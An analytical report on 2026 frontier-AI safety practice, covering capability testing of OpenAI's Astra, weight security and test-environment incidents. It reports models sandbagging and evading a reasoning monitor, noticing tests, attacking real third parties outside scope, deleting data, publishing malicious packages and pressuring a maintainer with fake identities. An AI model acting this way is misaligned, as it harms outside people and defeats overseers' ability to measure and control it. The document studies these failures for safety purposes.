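A model that refuses a dangerous question gets no credit for it, even if it knows the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the company's tests and safeguards for the model, reports that Astra scored 63% on 60 questions about the practical know-how behind biological weapons. OpenAI's cut-off, based on experts' answers, is 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90%, so whether Astra exceeds the cut-off depends on how the tester treats refusals.

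Counting refusals as correct answers probably overstates what the model knows, but that is safer than understating it. A lab can instead test a helpful-only version, which it has trained not to refuse. This is closer to what a thief could make from stolen weights. But the helpful-only version isn't always stronger. When OpenAI asked Astra to predict how mutations would affect a protein, the ordinary version scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version 0.35, and OpenAI used the higher score.

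### Getting the best performance out of it

In the next step, called elicitation, testers give the model good tools, plenty of time and several attempts at each task, because a determined attacker would do the same. OpenAI's framework calls for testing the model at its most capable settings, with the best software available for running it as an agent.

A lab can easily do too little of this. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its 2024 tests lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer, but it thought the risk of having substantially underestimated its models was low. However, an Anthropic employee wrote in a comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the tests had significantly underestimated the models. The employee added that the models were so far below the thresholds that better testing probably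 wouldn't have changed the conclusion.

This was a reasonable defence in 2024, but it gets weaker with every new model. To conclude that a model is safely below a threshold, a lab needs:

`M + E + G < T`

Here `M` is the ability the lab measured, `E` is what better elicitation could add, `G` is what the model could gain before the next test, and `T` is the threshold. The lab has measured only `M`. Anthropic originally tried to cover `E` and `G` with a fixed sixfold buffer in effective compute. It dropped this approach in October 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to show how large the buffer should be.

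*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another LessWrong post, criticises OpenAI for treating its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, when the point is to find an upper bound. That is the right goal, but testing alone seems unlikely to achieve it, because the testers may always have missed a better method. A lab can allow for this by leaving a wide margin and strengthening its protections before the margin runs out.

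### What OpenAI found in Astra

OpenAI divides its capability tests into automated ones, which are cheap enough to run on every model, and "deep dives", such as expert trials. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews the automated results and can either decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a deep dive.

After a few days of tests and some expert assessments, OpenAI concluded on August 6, 2026 that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking ability, and it announced this the next day. It then spent more than three weeks gathering better evidence.

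In one early result, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested. This benchmark contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. The model receives a description of each flaw and tries to turn the flaw into a working attack, with partial credit for intermediate steps.

OpenAI suspected that this score was inflated. The flaws were already public, so Astra's training data may have included them. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and succeeded with that. A real attacker could use the same knowledge against people who haven't updated their software. But the score is weak evidence of whether Astra can find zero-days.

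OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra ran its own code on the target much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and needed far less text to do it. It also found two zero-days and used them in its attacks. These are arguably better evidence of its ability than the score, since Astra could not have memorised them.

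Other tests also showed a large improvement. Irregular, an outside security lab, ran the last two in the table.

| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox Bench: 22 challenges, nearly all with zero-days, in software resembling OpenAI's internal systems | 10 solved | 1 solved |
| SRE-Bench: working out how 262 programs function without their source code, four attempts each | 99.2% | 68.7% |
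| FrontierCyber: 226 challenges in real software and hardware | 86 solved | 34 solved |
| CyScenarioBench: 10 long attack scenarios | 9 solved at least once | 6 solved at least once |

The most important evidence came from trials on real, widely used software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and some standard tools. They could supervise it for safety and check its results, but not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra could use the web and run up to 64 helper agents.

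In the browser trial, Astra found several zero-days and after 29 hours had a working attack that escaped the browser's sandbox. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours. In the operating system trial, Astra went from an ordinary user's account to full control of the machine within 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers and withheld the names of the products.

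On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical. Its explanation follows the first of the framework's two conditions, which concerns zero-days in many hardened systems. The trials are strong evidence that Astra can work without help and defeat serious defences. They are weaker evidence that it can do this across many systems, because OpenAI describes only two hardened targets.

Irregular's results partly point the other way. Astra found serious zero-days affecting browsers, phones and cloud databases, but it did not break into any fully hardened target and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Differences in elicitation could explain why Irregular's results were weaker than OpenAI's. OpenAI let Astra work for a day or more with web access and dozens of helpers, while Irregular tested it without access to the public internet. If that explains the gap, a competent outside test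 missed an ability that the lab's own experts found.

The system card gives numerical cut-offs for the biology tests, some of which OpenAI set with the help of a survey of 14 outside experts. It gives none for hacking, so OpenAI had to make a judgement. On the evidence, Critical was the reasonable rating.

OpenAI had already tightened its controls in August, when it only suspected that Astra was Critical, so the exact date of the verdict mattered less than it might have.

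### Acting on a suspicion

A lab can require stronger protections as soon as it cannot rule out a dangerous ability, or it can wait until tests show that the model has it. Anthropic's 2025 policy took the first approach. If the company could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed that threshold. Anthropic expected that it might do this for a substantial period without any test showing that the model was close to the threshold.

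Either approach can go wrong. A lab that acts on a false alarm slows its own research and makes the model less useful. Astra's extra checks, for example, can interrupt legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems. A lab that waits too long runs a dangerous model behind defences meant for a weaker one. Suppose a false alarm costs `F`, acting too late costs `L`, and the model has the ability with probability `p`. If the protections work, acting early is cheaper on average when:

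`p > F / (F + L)`

If acting too late would do 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, the lab should act once the probability of danger passes about 2%. Waiting for near-certainty would make sense only if false alarms did far more harm than missed dangers, which is hard to believe for a model that might be Critical.

However, this standard may end up covering every new model. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing these tests isn't strong evidence that the risk is high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic applied the stronger protections anyway, but found that its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking other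 companies and governments to act.

### How tests mislead

A test stops being informative once models get nearly everything right. For this reason, OpenAI has retired both benchmarks it used for its High threshold in hacking, and it may retire two of its four biology tests at that level.

Harder replacement tests can be expensive. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that the testing company EquiStamp was asked for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, one that would use serious unpublished flaws, or zero-days. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said that a single zero-day can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that the company would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, buying 20 zero-days for a test would cost $1 million to $2 million.

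A badly built test can also give away the answer. In one of OpenAI's protein tests, the model had to pick which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, and it wasn't supposed to know that only one would. Some versions of the model worked this out from a setting in the test environment whose name included "single_true". OpenAI has retired that test too.

Models increasingly detect that they are being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Astra for deception and sabotage. At the second-highest effort setting, 41% of Astra's written reasoning mentioned being tested, compared with 28% for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's figure was 51%. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

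Bad behaviour can also be hard to interpret when a model recognises that it is being tested. AISI gave Astra simulated hacking tasks in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs. It also often considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI could not tell how much this explained the attacks.

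For capability tests, the greater worry is sandbagging, in which a model does badly on purpose. OpenAI told Astra to do this on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, and its score fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

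Astra did this on instruction, which doesn't show that it would do so unprompted. Sandbagging only makes a model look weaker, so it can't explain the Critical finding. It could undermine the reassuring results, such as OpenAI's findings that Astra is below Critical in biology and below High in AI self-improvement. OpenAI's framework calls for testing methods that overcome sandbagging or, failing that, a cautious upper estimate of what the model could do. Without a reliable way to detect sandbagging, the upper estimate is the safer choice.

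### When outsiders should test

Outside evaluators could catch some of the lab's mistakes, but they often have less time and access than its own staff. Some told Axios they now get days with a new model instead of the weeks they used to get. They often share a single connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits. AISI, for instance, could not complete its tests of how well monitors can follow Astra when it works as an agent.

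Labs also decide whether outsiders get access at all. In its framework, OpenAI promises independent capability tests only if it thinks a model warrants them, and only "when available and feasible". Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers have to stay on good terms with the companies, and he attributed the short deadlines and limited access to this.

Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argues that release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests. Some evaluators therefore want outside testing during training. The case for this is strong for hacking capabilities. Four weeks before it released Astra, OpenAI suspected that the model was Critical, and a test just before launch would have come too late to inform the controls on its development.

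There are practical objections to testing a model during training. The model keeps changing, so a result may soon be out of date, and repeated tests would need more time and computing power, which evaluators already lack. Early access also exposes an unfinished model to more people and computer systems. OpenAI plans to recommend security controls to outside testers for their riskier work, but Chan doubts that any secure environment can reliably contain a model much smarter than the people who built it.

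A workable compromise might be to let outside evaluators test a few agreed checkpoints, such as the one before a large reinforcement learning run, on machines the lab secures and monitors. This would limit the cost and the number of exposed systems. The evaluators would still depend on the lab for access, so the lab would have to commit to the dates and the computing budget before it knew the results.

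## Judging whether model weights are protected from theft

A model that scores high on tests for dangerous abilities is more attractive to thieves, and the lab's safeguards against misuse don't protect anyone from a stolen copy. A lab with a dangerous model therefore needs to know who might try to steal the weights and whether it could stop them. No benchmark measures this, and most of the public evidence is the labs' own descriptions of their security.

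### RAND's five security levels

The usual standard for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation. They listed 38 ways to steal weights and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the strongest attacker a lab could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker the lab could probably stop | Rough size of the operation |
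|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A cybercrime syndicate or an insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state hacking agency on a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | One of the best such agencies on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

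SL1 and SL2 mostly require what any well-run technology company does, such as installing updates quickly and asking for more than a password at login. From SL3, a lab also has to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, cut the number of people who can access them, and run a programme to detect disloyal or compromised staff. For the highest levels, Nevo and colleagues proposed physical limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights, hardware that can run a model without releasing its weights, and completely isolated networks for training and research.

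A lab can't simply buy these last measures. Someone has to design the hardware, manufacture it through a supply chain that no foreign agency has compromised, and build datacentres around it, which takes years. The lab would also need to know how the best agencies attack and whether one of them has recruited a job applicant, and governments hold most of that information. Nevo and colleagues thought that labs could not reach SL5 at the time and would probably need help from national security agencies to do so.

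The scale measures attackers by how many people and how much money they have, but AI lets a small team do more with both. Ten criminals with a model as capable as Astra might carry out an operation that the scale assigns to a state. A lab's security level can therefore fall even if its defences stay the same.

### How a lab could show that it meets a level

A convincing case would start with an inventory of every copy of the weights and everyone who can reach one. This is hard to compile because copies can be in many places. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, shows that the company offered Claude Opus 4.6, then its best model, both directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A separate version of Claude for national security users ran on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where Anthropic did not monitor how people used it. An inventory has to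 cover all of these places, as well as the clusters where researchers train and test models.

The lab also needs people to attack its systems and find weaknesses it can fix, but it learns much less when they fail. If 20 independent attempts all fail, the true chance of success could still be as high as 14% per attempt at the usual 95% confidence level, and an attacker with that chance would probably get in within five tries. Hired attackers also have to obey the law and usually have weeks instead of years, so their failure is weak evidence that a lab has reached SL4 or SL5.

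An outside auditor can check whether the controls exist and work as the lab describes. Security certificates are a limited form of this check. Anthropic holds several common ones, including ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type 2, which show that a company manages its security in an organised way but not which attackers the company would stop.

Finally, the lab needs to explain in writing how this evidence applies to a particular attacker. For each route to the weights, the lab should state which controls block that route, how it knows they work, and what risk remains.

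Part of the argument can be a calculation. Weights are very large files (several terabytes, according to Anthropic), so a cap on outgoing data can slow a thief down. Copying them out takes:

`t = S / r`

Sending the weights out takes time `t = S / r`, where `S` is the size of the weights and `r` is the rate at which the thief can send data out. The lab can prevent the theft if it notices and blocks the transfer in less than `t`. Two terabytes would take about 33 minutes at one gigabyte per second and about 23 days at one megabyte per second.

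The cap is less effective if the thief compresses the weights first. Storing each number in a quarter of the space would cut the 23 days to under six, though it would reduce the model's quality somewhat. A cap on network traffic also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

### What the labs say about their own security

The labs claim much less than this in public. In February 2026, Anthropic described a programme designed to protect its weights against most non-state attackers, including criminals, activists and corporate spies. The programme did not cover states that use novel chains of zero-days, or insiders who can access systems that process the weights. Anthropic wrote that stopping them would take more investment in security than it had yet made.

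Anthropic repeated this in August and added that no frontier developer could yet stop such attackers, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). This would probably put every lab below SL4. Anthropic can't inspect its competitors' systems, but a lab that had reached SL4 would have good reason to advertise it.

The other labs' statements are older and harder to compare:

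- **xAI** made a similar claim in its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025. It wrote that its security was sufficient to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models, but gave little supporting detail.
- **Google DeepMind** uses RAND's scale in its *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025. It recommends about SL2 for models that cross its thresholds for weapons or cyber misuse, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. These are targets, so they don't reveal the company's present level.
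- **OpenAI** listed the controls it requires for High models in its April 2025 framework, but did not place itself on RAND's scale.
- **Meta** promised in its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 to protect its most dangerous models from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. This leaves it a lot of room.

Outside estimates are scarce. *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, puts its leading lab at SL2 in early 2026, with SL3 as its goal. The lab is fictional, so the forecast is only weak evidence about any real one.

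Anthropic has published more evidence than most labs, but readers still have to take much of it on trust. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes specific controls, names the company's certificates, and reports that 5.2% of employees worked on security or closely related jobs, just above the planned minimum of 5%. It also mentions audits and simulated attacks but doesn't give their detailed findings. The August 2026 report lists ten controls, and ai.rud.is points out that Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six.

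Some of this secrecy is justified because a list of weaknesses would help attackers. But outsiders can't tell whether the caveats are trivial. One solution would be for an auditor with full access to publish a verdict on which attackers the lab could stop, while keeping the details private.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard

The best-documented attempt by a lab to meet a security standard is Anthropic's activation of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025. These protections are meant for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 needed them, but could not rule it out.

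The security half of the standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The list of attackers was specific:

| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Activist hackers, criminal groups and terrorists | State programmes that specifically target Anthropic |
| Corporate espionage teams | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources, able to build novel attacks from zero-days |
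| State programmes that use broad, untargeted attacks | |
| Employees with no access to systems that process weights | Employees who have such access or can request it |

Anthropic introduced more than 100 new controls. An employee who needed access to the weights had to log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval, and the permission expired automatically. Staff computers could run only approved software, and changes to sensitive code needed extra review.

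Most of this was standard practice at security-conscious companies. The more experimental part was a cap on data leaving the systems that held weights. Anthropic called the cap preliminary and expected to lower it enough over time to make undetected theft very difficult. It had therefore activated the standard before one of the standard's most distinctive controls was fully effective.

The table's two entries about employees result from a late change. Until May 14, eight days before the activation, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic then excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, whether or not a state was involved. The label is misleading because Anthropic defines it by access instead of skill, so it covers a careless engineer who can request access to the weights but not a skilled hacker in the finance department, who counts as a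 basic insider.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, criticised Anthropic on the forum LessWrong for quietly weakening a requirement just before the company had to meet it. A standard set in advance is useful mainly because the lab can't adjust it when the deadline arrives. If Anthropic could not meet the original version, it could have said so publicly and explained why it was going ahead anyway.

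Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's list of changes. The weapons risk that ASL-3 addresses comes mainly from large numbers of people using an unprotected model. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that reliably bypasses its safeguards, than through theft. It also thought too few employees were capable of theft to change the risk much. For models that can do AI research, it argued that the main danger was sabotage by the model, which doesn't require anyone to steal the weights.

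The first reason is plausible but incomplete. If one employee published the weights, everyone would permanently have access to an unprotected model, whereas a lab can often fix a jailbreak within days or weeks. A small chance of such a leak may therefore deserve as much attention as a larger chance of a jailbreak.

The second reason is less convincing now. Anthropic's July 2026 policy recommends that developers of models able to automate research protect them from theft, even by top-tier states, and restrict what insiders can do with them. This recommendation applies at a higher level of capability than the 2025 standard did, so the two don't strictly contradict each other. But Anthropic now treats both theft and insiders as central dangers for models that do AI research.

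ASL-3 also corresponds to a lower RAND security level than its name suggests. SL3 covers insiders as well as criminal syndicates, but ASL-3 leaves out the insiders best placed to steal, so it is weaker than SL3 in at least this respect.

Another dispute concerns cloud companies. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a LessWrong post, argues that the "corporate espionage teams" in the standard include those at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. These companies run machines that hold Claude's weights, so an espionage team there would start with a large advantage.

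Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including approval by several people and protection against insiders. It could also argue that cloud staff who can reach the machines count as sophisticated insiders and are therefore out of scope. That may be the correct reading of the definition, but the standard would then exclude some of the competitors with the best opportunity to steal the weights, which few readers would guess from the phrase "corporate espionage teams".

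Anthropic's 2025 estimate that only about ten non-state groups could build novel zero-day attacks may also be out of date. Anthropic made it before models could find zero-days and exploit them in well-protected software without help. If criminals get such a model, the number of such groups could be much larger.

### What Anthropic recommends and what it promises

In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic recommends stronger security for the industry than it promises for itself. It has not adopted a stronger security standard for its more capable models.

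| Threshold | Security Anthropic recommends to the industry | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Precautions against opportunistic theft | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections |
| Help with novel chemical or biological weapons | Roughly SL4 | At least ASL-3 protections, applied to more uses of the model |
| Automated research | Roughly SL4, plus strong limits on insiders | Ambitious security research projects and comprehensive records of AI development |

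SL4 means stopping a standard operation by a leading state agency, and Anthropic acknowledges that it can't do this. Anthropic argues that it cannot promise to follow the recommendations if other labs don't, because a careful lab that stops would leave AI development to less careful ones. This is a reasonable argument against a unilateral pause. It is a weaker argument about security, because a lab can improve its defences without stopping, though it may have to move more slowly.

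Anthropic suggests that the right level of security depends on who might try to steal the weights. If competitors were bound by credible, industry-wide safety rules, they would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights. Without such rules, labs face the widest range of possible attackers, including each other.

In May 2026, Anthropic also changed its threshold for novel weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. In August, Anthropic wrote that its models might significantly help such groups but did not meet the new definition. Under the old wording, Anthropic would have found it much harder to argue that these models didn't yet need security at about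 SL4.

Meanwhile, Anthropic's models keep improving. The August report disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that is somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and that Anthropic does not plan to release. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) objected that Anthropic was still protecting Model 2's weights only to the ASL-3 standard, even though their theft would be extremely bad.

Anthropic expects the problem to get harder. ai.rud.is summarises three reasons from the August report:

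- Anthropic keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies in quality.
- Models are improving faster than defences.
- As Anthropic closes the other ways to copy a model's abilities, stealing the weights becomes comparatively more attractive.

### What the access failures of 2026 reached

Anthropic disclosed two failures involving contractors in its August report. In the first, a few people at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key, which lets software send requests to a model. They used it to query models outside their assigned work. This access was available for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Claude Mythos Preview without the usual filters for biological weapons. Anthropic learned of this in April from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. It found that nobody had reached the weights,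 customer data or its core networks.

SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that a group had gained unauthorised access to Mythos and had so far avoided offensive tasks, reportedly to escape detection. This may or may not be the same case. Ram Varadarajan, head of the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that the breach required only a contractor, a URL pattern and a guess.

The second failure was much larger. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological weapons filters did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. About 50,000 contractors had access, and they produced roughly 133 million exchanges. Their employers had vetted them, but often poorly. The Next Web explains that the setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later had a model search the transcripts the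 company had kept, and staff read the most relevant ones. They found no clearly concerning misuse.

Neither failure exposed the weights, because people can use a model without being able to copy its files. But access can still lead to partial theft through distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers and trains another model to imitate them. Anthropic considers about 10,000 transcripts enough for a successful attack if they make the imitator measurably better at risky tasks. thezvi thought distillation was the main worry with the stolen key. Two weeks would be plenty of time to collect 10,000 answers, although Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk to be low.

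The second failure also reveals a weakness in Anthropic's inventory. The company had activated ASL-3 partly to put these filters in place, but they were missing on one of its own platforms from the beginning. In its February 2026 report, it didn't consider the platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic now thinks undiscovered problems of this kind are more likely. There could also be copies of the weights missing from its inventory, and its controls can't protect copies that nobody has listed.

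In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had broken into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), the agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which rewards people for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

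The intrusion did not spread to the weights, which is encouraging. This may be because Anthropic separates networks of different sensitivity so that an attacker in one can't easily move to another. But Cathedral was a research team demonstrating a weakness, and a thief might have kept going for months. Salary records and private messages could also help a foreign agency find an employee who is short of money or unhappy at work. Anthropic's security standard doesn't cover a recruited employee with access to the weights.

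The fourth case did involve an alleged insider. TechSpot reported in October that police had arrested an OpenAI engineer on October 9, accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, and the engineer has since pleaded not guilty. A hidden microphone could capture research plans or security arrangements, but not terabytes of weights. Controls such as two-person approval wouldn't prevent that kind of spying, and any secrets it captured could make a later theft easier.

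None of the four cases is evidence that anyone has stolen a frontier model. They are also poor evidence that the weights are safe, because nobody involved is known to have seriously tried to steal them. All four began with a vendor, outside software or a staff member rather than with the most heavily guarded systems, and a patient attacker would probably start in the same places.

### Whether the strongest security would stop fast research

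The main objection to SL5 is that researchers could not work quickly under it. They constantly install new software, move data and code between systems, and share results with colleagues. On an isolated network, each of these steps may need a separate check. A lab that accepted the delays might lose its lead to a competitor with weaker security.

Anthropic's doubts about whether isolated networks are feasible partly support this. The best evidence would be a published figure for how much productivity is lost in its prototype environments.

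But labs have been able to do frontier research under some strict controls, such as OpenAI's ban on live internet access during training. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that its extra code reviews had not significantly slowed its engineers, because Claude helped review routine changes. AI may also reduce the work that other checks require, although a lab would then depend on a model to guard its own weights.

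Serving customers also requires little outgoing data. Ten million answers an hour, at four kilobytes each, come to 40 gigabytes an hour. A thief who could use all of that capacity would still need 50 hours to copy out two terabytes of weights. A lab could therefore set a tight cap on outgoing data from a system that only answers questions. Research clusters are harder to restrict, because large files have to move in and out of them.

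The commercial case for isolation depends on how much it slows the lab down. Suppose a lab is six months ahead of its competitors and isolation makes its research 20% slower. In a year it would do 9.6 months' work and lose 2.4 months of its lead. A theft could erase at most its six-month lead. Even if isolation prevented theft completely, it would make commercial sense only if the chance of theft that year were above 40%.

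This calculation leaves out the harm a stolen model could do to everyone else, which is the main reason to protect it. A lab that considers only its own competitive position will therefore tend to choose too little security, even if it estimates the risk of theft correctly. Rules that applied to all labs would change this, because competitors would have to slow down too.

A less burdensome option is to isolate only the most capable models and let researchers do the rest of their work on ordinary systems. Anthropic took a milder step with Model 2, thezvi notes, by first using it only in places with better controls. Such restrictions are difficult because researchers want the best model for their everyday work, and the lab gains the most from it when they use it everywhere.

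## Checking the environments where models are trained and tested

Besides securing a model's weights against outsiders, a lab has to keep the model away from outsiders' computers while training and testing it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI disclosed that models under test had acted against real people or organisations. OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated environment before attacking Hugging Face. The models in Anthropic's and AISI's tests did not need to break out because they already had internet access.

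### Why a test can be riskier than public use

The public uses a frontier model with filters, monitoring and standing instructions that discourage harmful actions. Testers remove much of this to measure what the model can do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, on one hacking test, a model's tendency to compromise the surrounding infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions.

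Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, said labs' published evaluations may not have represented how they used their models internally. The public may therefore hear mostly about the safer version.

Hacking tests carry an extra danger because the model's task is to attack something. Models that persist and look for unusual routes do better on these tests, and a model that strays onto the wrong machine will already be carrying out an attack when it reaches it.

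Labs also repeat these tests thousands of times. If a model has a one in 10,000 chance of doing something harmful in a single run, 100 runs would miss the problem 99% of the time, but 50,000 runs would almost certainly produce at least one case.

Finally, the environment is often older than the model. Astra was far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at breaking software that resembles OpenAI's internal systems, so an unchanged environment that could contain Sol might not contain Astra.

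### The incidents Anthropic found in its own records

Anthropic began searching its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The company found three incidents, which involved six runs and three organisations.

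All three happened in capture-the-flag challenges in an environment run by Irregular, the outside security lab that also tested Astra. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Claude ran without the usual filters and monitoring, though it had been through its normal safety training.

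Claude Opus 4.7 caused the most serious harm. Irregular had given a fictional target company a name that matched a real company's web domain. In four runs, Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company and attacked that instead. It obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic later added that Claude had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In all four runs Claude eventually recognised that the system was real, but this never led it to stop.

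Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, Claude had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if it was connected to the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the year on the computers was 2026.

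An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped by itself after identifying the target as real, but when Anthropic reran the model from various points in the transcript, it usually continued the attack.

Nobody noticed any of this at the time. Neither company knew the connection was open, and neither had carefully checked every route to the internet before starting. Nobody was watching the logs live, and for most evaluations Anthropic only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could initially reach hadn't detected the intrusions either.

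In August, while collecting transcripts for METR's independent investigation, Anthropic found more runs with internet access that its retrospective search had missed. They included a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems after being unable to abort its task.

Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. This review found the same four incidents again and no others as severe. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that the incidents were not caused by a model deciding to break out. Each of the seven runs involved lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so a live monitor would have had plenty of time to stop them.

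Anthropic also changed its explanation of what had gone wrong. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude kept saying that its surroundings were simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September. When Anthropic edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue.

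The later explanation is more convincing, but the two are compatible. A sealed environment would have prevented all four incidents, and a more careful model would have stopped when it found the environment open. In August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had also hacked a third party after an outside testing company misconfigured the test environment, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). A lab that hires an outside tester therefore has to check the tester's network as well as its own.

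### The incident at the UK AI Security Institute

AISI's *Incident Report*, published on August 4, 2026, covers 122 runs in which seven models attacked simulated networks. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' hacking filters. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

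| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. The maintainer refused. The agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

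Part of the cause was again a mistake in the set-up. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the intended scope. This can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

The scope was also incomplete. OpenAI notes that the prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems that were off limits. But the law firm Pinsent Masons, citing AISI's technical report, says AISI had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do on the internet. AISI had previously thought such instructions might be unnecessary for models with safety training.

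The misbehaviour started on July 25, and AISI noticed it on July 28, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. AISI had no monitor built to watch the evaluation itself. It ended every run within about an hour of the alert.

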